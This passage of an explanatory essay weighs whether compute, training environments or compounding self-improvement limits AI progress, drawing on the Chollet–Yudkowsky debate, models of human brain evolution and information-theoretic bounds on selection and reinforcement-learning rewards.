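Computation still gets far more money than environments. OpenAI's research computing is projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026, while Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments. This gap doesn't show that environments matter less, because an inexpensive input can still limit progress. The interviewees' main complaint was that quality falls when they try to produce tasks faster, which more money doesn't quickly fix.

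Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) accepts that better environments drove a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. But it argues that environments had been improving all along, so their effect was already part of the trend, and there was little reason to expect a sudden jump once companies got hold of "good" ones. It also guesses that environment quality is probably not the most important factor in AI progress.

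*SPADE* (2026), a paper on synthetic training environments, reports a growing consensus that the next thing to scale is environments rather than algorithms. It cites a 2025 paper by David Silver and Rich Sutton as the clearest statement of this view. The view is consistent with Sutton's earlier essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which took good environments for granted. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* argues that no amount of experience in a fixed world can replace experience of more worlds. In the experiments of *RLVE* (2025), adding training environments improved results on unseen ones. However, these are mostly claims about the diversity of environments, and a diverse set of environments can still be easy.

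### Chollet and the octopus

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, defended something close to the strong claim in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that it exists only as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He compared improving the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

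Chollet asked what would happen to a human brain in the body of an octopus, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He pointed to children who grew up without human company and could not learn language afterwards. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thought that even today our surroundings offer no more than our brains can already use, so the environment is the bottleneck. He expected that an AI with a superhuman brain would run into the same limit, and that AI would go on improving at the roughly steady pace of civilisation as a whole.

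His best example is the person born 10,000 years ago. Much the same brain achieves far more in a modern city than in a Stone Age camp, so the environment clearly matters a great deal. But a better brain might still achieve more in the modern city than an ordinary one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Much of his reply is that Chollet's premises are just as true of chimpanzees. Their bodies, companions and surroundings also shape what they can do, yet humans still became far more capable. Anyone who argues that intelligence can't rise much above the present level has to explain why the same argument didn't apply to chimpanzees.

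### Why there can be a free lunch

Chollet also relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when the results are averaged over all possible problems, each counted equally. He took this to show that general intelligence does not exist, only intelligence for particular problems.

Coin flips illustrate why the theorem is true. Suppose all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely, and the first two flips come up heads. Only two sequences start that way, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so any rule for predicting the third flip will be right half the time. The same is true for sequences of any length. Even after a thousand heads in a row, as many sequences continue with tails as with heads, so past flips don't help predict the next one.

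In our world, though, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will very probably land heads again. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed that people used it to infer limits on what AI can do. The 20-bit lock that gives no feedback is as hopeless as the theorem suggests, but the lock that reports how many bits are correct has structure that a searcher can use.

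Yudkowsky used coins to show what "more general" can mean in a world with patterns. The simplest forecaster always gives heads a 73% chance. A better one uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails, the chance that the next flip is heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This gives 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule assumes no particular bias at first and adjusts to whatever bias the coin has. A person can go further and notice that the flips repeat in a cycle.

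If each forecaster always bets on the side it considers likelier, and picks at random when the two are equal, these are the shares of flips it gets right in the long run:

| Sequence | Fixed 73% rule | Laplace's rule | Someone who also spots cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 73% heads | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Random, 7% heads | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeating | 33% | 67% | nearly 100% |
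| Heads, tails, repeating | 50% | 25% | nearly 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Laplace's rule does worse than chance when heads and tails alternate, because it favours whichever side has just pulled ahead. Over all possible sequences, such losses exactly cancel the gains. But the person in the last column does at least as well as the others in every row, and cycles like those in the table occur in the real world. Solomonoff induction, at the far end of Yudkowsky's scale, is an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the sequence and favours the short ones. No real computer can carry it out, but it shows that prediction could be much better than ours.

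The theorem therefore doesn't support the strong claim. The weak claim still holds, because which methods work well depends on what patterns the world contains. One participant in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* thought the only valid argument in Chollet's essay was the last one, that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

### How much experience is enough?

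Chollet is right that a mind needs experience to get good at anything. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. His example was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. Human players learn from old games and living masters, and no person could reinvent that skill alone and then beat professionals.

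That is strong evidence against the idea that a single system can't outgrow the culture around it, but it is less clear how far the result generalises. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so three days of self-play gave the program all the feedback it needed. A chemist has to run experiments to test a theory, and Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) also raises the concern that such real-world feedback is scarce. Yudkowsky acknowledged that someone might draw a sharp line between Go and general reasoning, but saw no reason to believe in one.

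The two also disagreed about the historical record. Chollet thought science had progressed at a roughly constant rate even though the effort going into it had grown exponentially. Yudkowsky largely agreed about recent decades, but blamed badly run institutions for the lack of acceleration. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who liked parts of Chollet's essay, thought science had been speeding up, because each advance supplies tools for the next.

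Chollet's boldest claim was that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would still have to wait for their programs to run. If so, the environment would cut the potential speedup by 95%, but the researchers would still make fifty years of progress in one year.

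## The view that gains compound, and what human evolution shows

Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers only think faster, while the third view is about searchers that also get better at searching. Its proponents accept that every search needs computation and an environment, but they doubt that either holds progress back for long, because a better searcher can also supply more of both.

### An argument from 1965

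The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

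The conclusion needs a further premise about the size of the improvements. An endless series of improvements adds up to only twice the first if each is half as large as the one before, but the total grows without limit if each is 10% larger. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats Good's argument as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much a mind gains when it puts its earlier gains into improving itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom he quotes, stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

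Yudkowsky compares the possibilities to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same average would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

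For AI, too, the speed would depend on both the return and the delay. If returns shrink quickly, self-improvement slows to a stop. If they are just above break-even, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which Yudkowsky says is roughly the view of the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expects large returns with short delays. An AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers in far less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

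### Folding in the curve

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of human intelligence. He starts with a curve that plots how intelligent a line of animals has become against the total selection that has acted on it so far. The curve is a straight line if each extra unit of selection adds as much intelligence as the last, and it flattens if improvements get harder to find. He thinks the curve for our ancestors was straight or bent moderately upwards.

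Natural selection pushed our ancestors along this curve from outside. Cleverer hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) did not make mutation and selection work better, so steady pressure produced steady gains. Yudkowsky "folds in" the curve by keeping its shape but letting the mind's own intelligence supply the pressure. Each gain then speeds up the next, so intelligence grows at an accelerating rate even if the curve is a straight line.

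A toy calculation shows how much the result depends on the shape of the curve relating ability to improvement work. C is the improvement work done so far, ability depends only on C, and both start at 1. An outside searcher adds one unit of work a year, so C reaches 11 after ten years. A self-improving mind instead adds work at a rate equal to its current ability.

| How ability depends on the work done | After 10 years, outside searcher | After 10 years, folded in |
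|---|---|---|
| 1 + ln C (returns fall sharply) | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| √C (returns fall moderately) | 3.3 | 6 |
| C (constant returns) | 11 | about 22,000 |
| C² (rising returns) | 121 | infinite after 1 year |

With the logarithm, folding the gains back in barely helps. With the square root, growth that would have slowed becomes steady, at half a unit a year. With the straight line, ability doubles about every eight months. The infinity in the last row means only that something outside the calculation would have to stop the growth before it got that far.

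Yudkowsky expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern. A mind that is too weak to find improvements comparable to those natural selection made over long periods gets stuck, as he thought every AI of 2013 had. A mind above that threshold improves explosively, and few minds should stay in between for long. But if returns follow a square-root curve, a mind can make slow, steady progress indefinitely.

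The calculation also leaves out the environment. In natural selection, the living world tested every mutation. A mind that redesigns itself needs some other way to tell better designs from worse ones.

### How a mutation spreads

Yudkowsky estimates that our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to become modern humans. If improvements had become ten times harder to find, the second step should have taken far longer. He grants that these markers are somewhat arbitrary and that the cognitive distance between them is hard to measure.

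His better argument comes from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers an advantage s, so that they leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the average individual leaves. In a population of N individuals:

- the chance that the mutation spreads to everyone is about 2s;
- if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

Yudkowsky calculates how long a mutation with a 3% advantage takes to spread through a population of 500,000. Twice the natural logarithm of 500,000 is about 26.24, and dividing that by 0.03 gives about 875 generations, or some 20,000 years at 23 years per generation. The mutation has only a 6% chance of spreading each time it arises, so it has to arise about 17 times, on average, before it succeeds once.

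| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 20,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 200,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2 million |

A new mutation with advantage s has a 2s chance of spreading, so on average it adds 2s² to the population's fitness. If the typical advantage falls tenfold, the same supply of mutations brings only a hundredth of the gain. A mutation with an advantage of 0.03% would need longer to spread than the whole time since *Homo erectus*. So if brain improvements had become sharply less valuable as brains got better, brain evolution should have almost stopped. It didn't, and Yudkowsky concludes that returns cannot have fallen sharply.

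Yudkowsky thinks selection on intelligence probably became much stronger, because competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does. But he points out that stronger selection doesn't make sharply falling returns more plausible, since each mutation still needs a decent advantage to spread. Far more selection would therefore mean far more improvement, and humans would be much further ahead of chimpanzees than the short time since the two lines split suggests.

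Selection is also limited when mutations build on one another, because a mutation that helps only in the presence of another can't spread until the other is common. If each takes 875 generations to spread, only about 90 could have spread one after another since *Homo erectus*, though many unrelated ones could have spread in parallel. Yudkowsky uses this kind of limit to explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection on them was intense.

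However, the formulas set a minimum for the reproductive advantage of each mutation and don't directly measure gains in intelligence. A tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large reproductive reward, for example if everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverest. Yudkowsky accepts this exception but thinks only a contrived reading of the evidence would make it important. It may be broader than he allows, because whenever people compete with each other, the reward goes to being cleverer than one's rivals, and that reward can stay large while the gains in ability shrink.

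Even if evolution's gains followed a straight line, engineers' gains might not. Like Shulman and Bostrom, Yudkowsky expects engineers to find the steps easier than evolution did. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has almost never produced because the half-finished versions are useless. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the human level, because evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to humans. This is reasonable if AI gains abilities in roughly the same order as animals did. But chess programs beat the world champion long before any AI had the general abilities of a mouse, so the order can be very different.

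### Was evolution selecting for the right thing?

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build power stations. To people who think gains compound, this suggests that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do. Paul Christiano offered a different explanation in a 2018 blog post. Ngo named it the changing selection pressures argument in 2020, according to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*.

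Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution was not selecting for it. For most of our ancestors' history, selection hardly rewarded scientific ability or the accumulation of knowledge. When it began to, those abilities rose quickly from a very low level. He argued that a trait under constant selection tends to improve gradually, but other traits can change abruptly. He suggested that selection might not have favored something so useful because it favors traits for their immediate benefits, not for future ones, and because it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know.

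AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. He still expected it to rise fast, predicting that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

If he is right, the jump came from a change in what the environment rewarded, and the searcher need not have improved. His argument also undermines Yudkowsky's curve, because the curve is based on a record of selection for other things. The same amount of selection might produce much more technological ability if it aimed at that ability directly, but we can't infer how much from that record.

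Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument in an online exchange. Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the same brains could later build a nuclear plant. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in the time available, he argued, so fairly small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to open up many abilities at once, and AI developers could come across a similar change. He also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, saying that Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently from hominids but had not shown that its progress would be smooth.

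The reply makes a good case that such changes exist. It is weaker as a forecast, because developers who test for usefulness at every stage may find many intermediate designs that evolution had no reason to keep. Yudkowsky conceded that systems such as GPT-3 were covering wide areas in a shallow way, a somewhat smoother path than the one evolution took. AI has since improved fairly smoothly as effective compute grew, as Christiano expected. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about a kind of design that developers may not have reached yet.

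In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo divided the argument into two questions. Would simple changes make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? Will people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs? He put his confidence at about 50% for the first and 30% for the second.

His doubts about the first come partly from the arithmetic of copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners lasts 10 steps on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts 20 steps, and at 99%, 100. A small improvement in copying may therefore take culture from nearly useless to very useful, whatever selection was doing before. On the second question, Ngo thought developers might spend years looking in the wrong direction. If they then found a simple change, they would have much more computing power to use it with,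 and progress would jump.

### Learning that outlives the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope explains the human jump in capability without any sudden improvement in the brain. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die. Only genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those very slightly each time. Humans found a way to pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation could start from the knowledge of the last.

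Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes one step. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, that is still equivalent to more than 100,000 updates per generation, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. These are guesses, and one update to a brain may not carry as much useful information as one step of selection. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, culture would still be about 1,000 times faster.

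On this account, human brains could have improved gradually while their achievements jumped. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste left to eliminate. They put most of their computation into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total on tuning GPT-4's design as on the final training run. He also mentions a well-known method that ran one learning process inside another, where the inner process used 10 to 40 times more computation. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

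Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. He doesn't rule out rapid improvement, since AIs could speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists do. But he thinks arguments for either have to be based on how AI works, and he expects smaller jumps than the one culture gave humans.

Chollet's example of the person born 10,000 years ago supports Pope. However, a chimpanzee brought up in a modern city does not learn to read, so some change in the brain had to come first. Yudkowsky and Pope may each have half of the explanation. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how the halves could fit together, with culture driving the expansion of the brain. Bigger brains could store more culture, and more culture would make bigger brains more useful. This loop would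 compound, although much of the growth would be in the knowledge available to each newborn, which is part of its environment.

### Why did human brains grow?

Brain size is the part of this history that researchers can measure. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a braincase volume of 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus* and about 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals, a rise that took about 3 million years. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) compiled measurements of 285 fossil braincases and separated growth within each species from differences between species. Brains grew relative to bodies within species, and this growth was faster in later species. Püschel and colleagues note that this fits a feedback loop between brain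 size and social life, culture, technology or language.

The pattern supports the compounding view, but another analysis shows less steady growth. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found little growth between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, then half a million years of growth, then 800,000 years of near standstill. Growth resumed about 700,000 years ago. A self-reinforcing process should not pause for 800,000 years unless something outside it, such as food or climate, determines whether a bigger brain is a net advantage. The later growth does show, however, that brain size had not reached a permanent limit.

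Brain size is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. Yudkowsky himself thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works.

None of these measurements shows what caused the growth. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to find out with a mathematical model of a female population. Each female divides her energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain costs a lot of energy to run, but it stores skills, and she uses the skills to get more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge:

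- ecological: she works alone against nature, for example to find food;
- cooperative: she and a partner work together against nature;
- competition between individuals: she tries to outwit one other female;
- competition between groups: she and a partner try to outwit another pair.

The researchers then looked for the mixture of challenges under which females would evolve the brain and body size of modern humans. The best match was about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. This mixture produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with 1.31 kg in real women.

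Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of growing a large brain herself. Competition between individuals could make brains larger, but it left bodies smaller than ours. With too much competition, getting energy from large-brained rivals became so difficult that brain growth was no longer worthwhile, and females reproduced early instead. If the model is right, rivalry did not drive human brain growth, which makes the exception to Yudkowsky's argument less worrying.

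In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when the environment was hard and extra skill kept bringing in a good deal of extra energy, even for individuals who were already skilled. The model therefore combines part of each of the last two views. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have kept the gains from skill high by giving young people more and more to learn, but they did not model culture directly.

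González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended the model to follow evolution over time. Starting from *Australopithecus*-like ancestors, the simulated brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. Selection directly favoured only a higher number of mature egg follicles, which determine fertility in the model, and not a larger brain. Under hard ecological conditions and what looks like accumulating culture, the mutations that enlarged the brain also tended to raise the follicle count later in life, so the brain grew as a by-product. When González-Forero set the genetic link between brain size and follicle count to zero, brain size did not evolve.

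This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so direct selection for brains is impossible. The model shows that human-sized brains can evolve without such selection, but not whether they did. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018), a commentary on the earlier version, took the more usual view. Human children stay small and vulnerable for longer while their brains grow, and McElreath thought the explanation must lie in how the brain helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If large brains did evolve as a by-product, Yudkowsky's curve becomes hard to interpret, because its horizontal axis is supposed to measure selection for intelligence.

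The 60-30-10 mixture deserves similar caution, because the researchers picked those percentages for giving the right brain and body size, so the match is not an independent test. The path that evolution took is a better test, and the model's results on it are mixed. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, report a reasonable fit for our own species. But simulated Neanderthals reached their full brain size within about 1.1 million years, much sooner than the fossils indicate. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, swung between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settled at the right size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the answer from this single model as relatively uncertain and want researchers to test it against rival models.

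*A Paleoeconomic Theory of Encephalization* (Horan, Shogren and Bulte, 2008) presents an economic model of how brain growth could end. Among hominids foraging on the savanna, bigger brains, better tools and division of labour reinforce each other, so ability compounds. As the hominids come to dominate their surroundings, food gets easier to find, a still bigger brain brings less benefit, and brain growth eventually stops. This is consistent with the slight fall in human brain size over the last 10,000 years, though other explanations are possible.

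### Only successful planets have observers

Nearly all this evidence comes from one lineage on one planet, and that lineage produced the people asking the question. Shulman and Bostrom's second premise had the same weakness. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a billion, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so we can infer very little about the difficulty from the fact that evolution produced us. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

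Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers, in a simplified version of an analysis by Shulman and Bostrom. Many people each try to open five locks in a row within five hours. Some of the locks take 10 hours on average and others take 100, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the 100-hour locks take hardly any longer than the 10-hour ones. A 100-hour lock is about ten times less likely to open in any given minute, but that chance is the same in every minute, so the lock's difficulty affects how many people succeed and has almost no effect on when they open it. On average, the successful lockpickers' five openings divide the five hours into six roughly equal parts of 50 minutes.

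If the history of life contained a few very unlikely steps, they should similarly be spread across billions of years. The origin of life is a candidate, as are complex cells and many-celled organisms, which took about a billion years each. Such a step is unlikely to have occurred in a period as short as the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, or even the 50 million years or so since our mouse-like ancestors. Yudkowsky concludes that his evidence from hominids still mostly holds. Under some theories of how to reason about one's own existence, no correction for this effect is needed.

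But the lock example covers only one kind of luck, a long wait for an unlikely event. Our ancestors may also have been lucky in their circumstances: perhaps returns on intelligence usually fall off early, and stayed high in our case because of the unusual combination of features that Ngo listed. Elephants, crows and dolphins are clever too, and none of them built a civilisation. If gains levelled off in a thousand lineages and continued in one, anyone studying the fossils would belong to that one. A straight curve for hominids could then be a rare exception, and AI developers would have no reason to expect the same curve.

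Christiano's and Pope's explanations are less exposed to this problem, since they describe how the jump happened and don't depend on how likely it was. The fixation formulas apply equally to fruit flies. Evidence from other living species also avoids most of the problem, because we can study those species whether or not their ancestors' gains continued. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that diet was consistently associated with brain size in primates, with some support for social life as well. In carnivores, home range size was the best predictor. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that primates that travel further each day, a sign of harder foraging, have larger brains, and that population density, a rough measure of social complexity, has a weaker effect. These are correlations, and a bigger brain might be what allows an animal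 to range further. Still, they are consistent with González-Forero and Gardner's model, in which finding food mattered more than dealing with other members of the species.

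## How much a selection process can learn from each trial

The three views differ first on which input is scarce. On the compute view, processing is scarce, because a search that performs more operations can test more candidates. On the environment view, the scarce input is information, because a searcher learns what works only from its environment's responses to trials. If each response reveals very little, faster chips may not help much. Defenders of compounding gains expect a better searcher to need fewer responses. Information theory can quantify this dispute because it measures how much a response can reveal.

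The same measure applies to natural selection. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (Frank, 2009) describes selection as a population capturing information about its environment. For example, if thick fur spreads in a cold place, the gene pool comes to reflect the climate.

### Measuring selection in bits

One bit is the information that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Finding the code of a 20-bit lock requires halving the possibilities 20 times. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3.

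Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies this to offspring. If two parents have 16 children in a stable population, an average of two go on to breed. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection exerts at most 3 bits of pressure. With four children per couple, half of them go on to breed, and the limit is 1 bit.

Picking the best half of a population as parents can settle at most one yes-or-no question, because a type's share of the parents can be at most double its share of the population. Suppose half the animals carry version A of a gene and half carry version B. If the best half are exactly the A carriers, A goes from 50% to 100%, which settles which version is better. If a second gene also matters, only a quarter of the animals carry the good version of both. Keeping the best half can raise their share only to 50%, so it can't settle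 both questions.

A commenter, Goetz, objected that sorting n organisms into a fitter half and a less fit half takes about n bits, not one. For example, there are 70 ways to choose four of eight animals, so identifying the fittest four takes 6.1 bits. Both figures are correct because one bit measures how far selection shifts the make-up of the parents, while n bits measures the information needed to list the survivors. Biologists have disagreed about how much of that information can end up in the genes.

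### Speed limits for evolution

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) made an early estimate of how much information natural selection accumulates. He defined genetic information by how improbable a genotype would be by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His figure for this loss, 0.199, converts to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained around 10<sup>8</sup> bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

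*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden first derived in 1995. If each couple has N offspring, a species gains at most about log<sub>2</sub>(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. Worden counts only information expressed in observable traits. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species that is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed. The limit covers all traits together, including the immune system and muscles, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. His model assumes that an animal's genes determine its chance of having offspring, regardless of which animals it competes with, and he concedes that his mathematics is not rigorous.

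In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer, which Worden quotes to argue against it. In MacKay's model, each individual has a genome of G bits, each good or bad. Fitness is the number of good bits, like the score on the lock that displays how many bits are correct. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain about √G bits with sexual reproduction, which shuffles the parents' genes.

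For example, if each genome has 10,000 random bits, the average individual has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50, and the best half average about 5,040. Selection therefore adds about 40 good bits in one generation. Shuffling the survivors' bits then restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain about as much again. If G is 10<sup>8</sup> bits, Worden's figure for the information in the human genome, √G is 10,000 bits per generation.

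Worden calls it absurd to assume that the benefits of good genes simply add up. Cells get energy from chains of chemical reactions, and a chain fails if any enzyme in it fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. In the lock analogy, he thinks real organisms get much less partial credit than MacKay allowed. MacKay had also tried a version in which pairs of genes interact, and the gain was still of order √G, but interactions between pairs are much simpler than those in an eye or a brain, where many parts must all fit together.

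Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information as how much selection makes the outcome differ from what mutation and chance alone would have produced. In a population of N, the gain per generation is at most N × C, or 2N × C if selection acts on both parents. C, a measure of how much fitness varies, is the average over the parents of log<sub>2</sub> of their relative fitness. When only the best half breed, each parent has twice the average fitness, so C is 1 bit and the bound for one-parent reproduction is N bits, which matches Goetz's count.

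That bound is N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's bounds, which leave out chance. To establish a new gene in a single generation, selection has to stop every individual except its one carrier from breeding. Hledík and colleagues show that this gains only one bit per unit of C. A slight advantage over many generations can gain up to N bits per unit, because it makes the final outcome more likely without determining every step.

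The limits differ enormously over the two million years in which the human brain grew most, or about 87,000 generations of 23 years.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total over 87,000 generations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 25,000 bits (3 kilobytes) | Chance plays no part in which genes spread |
| Worden, brain only | under 1 | under 87,000 bits (11 kilobytes) | Genes fix each animal's chance of breeding |
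| MacKay, with sex | about 10,000 | all 10<sup>8</sup> bits after about 10,000 generations | Good genes add up |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 52 million bits (6.5 megabytes) | Population of 10,000, weak selection on each gene |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Hledík and colleagues also think gains as fast as their example are unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and some reversed earlier progress. But their result weakens Worden's case, because many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, and those traits may have evolved far faster than he allows. His objection is stronger for machinery that works only when complete.

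Even Worden's 11 kilobytes might be enough for a large change in ability. All these limits apply to genes, and a gene that improves learning lets the brain collect much more information through the senses during life.

The gap between the limits also shrinks if we count trials instead of generations. A population of N gives N trials per generation, so Hledík and colleagues' bound comes to about one or two bits per trial when the best half breed. They point out that the maximum rate of gain in genetic algorithms rises in proportion to N, the number of candidates the computer has to score. Extra compute can therefore yield more information, as long as the environment can score the extra candidates.

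### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. If the environment returns only pass or fail, the reward carries at most one bit, whether the attempt took a second or a month. For a success rate p, the average is

p log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − p)) bits.

At a success rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred episodes, so it adds 0.066 bits to the average. A failure carries 0.0145 bits and adds 0.014 bits. The total is about 0.081 bits per episode.

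| Success rate | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit | Tokens per bit, at 10,000 per episode | Bits if the model saw the answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 124,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 679 | 6.8 million | 13.3 |

(Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The last column assumes that each task has exactly one right answer.)

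The reward is pass or fail in every row of the table, but it carries almost 700 times less information when the task is nearly impossible. It also carries little when success is nearly certain. A success rate of 99% gives 0.081 bits, the same as a rate of 1%.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this to AI training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). When a model learns to predict text, it gets up to 16 bits of information from each token early in training and perhaps 3 later on. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, it may have to write more than 10,000 tokens to get at most one bit, and it may need perhaps a million on tasks that take people an hour or two. Ord estimated that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He suspects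 that models will therefore gain depth in the skills they train on, but less breadth.

Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may learn less than the ceiling allows, and a graded score could raise that ceiling. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters, while much of what a model learns from the internet is trivia, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. AI companies' choice of training tasks also suggests that some bits are worth more than others. The reward carries 0.14 bits at a success rate of 2%, roughly where Barber and Denain's interviewees start to find a task useful, and 0.88 bits at 70%, where a lab might drop it, so the companies can't simply be maximising bits. A model may learn something from a rare success on a hard task that it wouldn't learn from another success on a familiar one.

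A small experiment is consistent with the idea that models learn poorly from a reward that only marks answers right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three kinds of reward for a small model that answers questions with a search tool. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in every comparison at equal training length, even when the test was also scored by exact matches. The experiment used one model and three runs per reward, and it doesn't establish why the exact-match reward did badly.

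### How few bits a good learner needs

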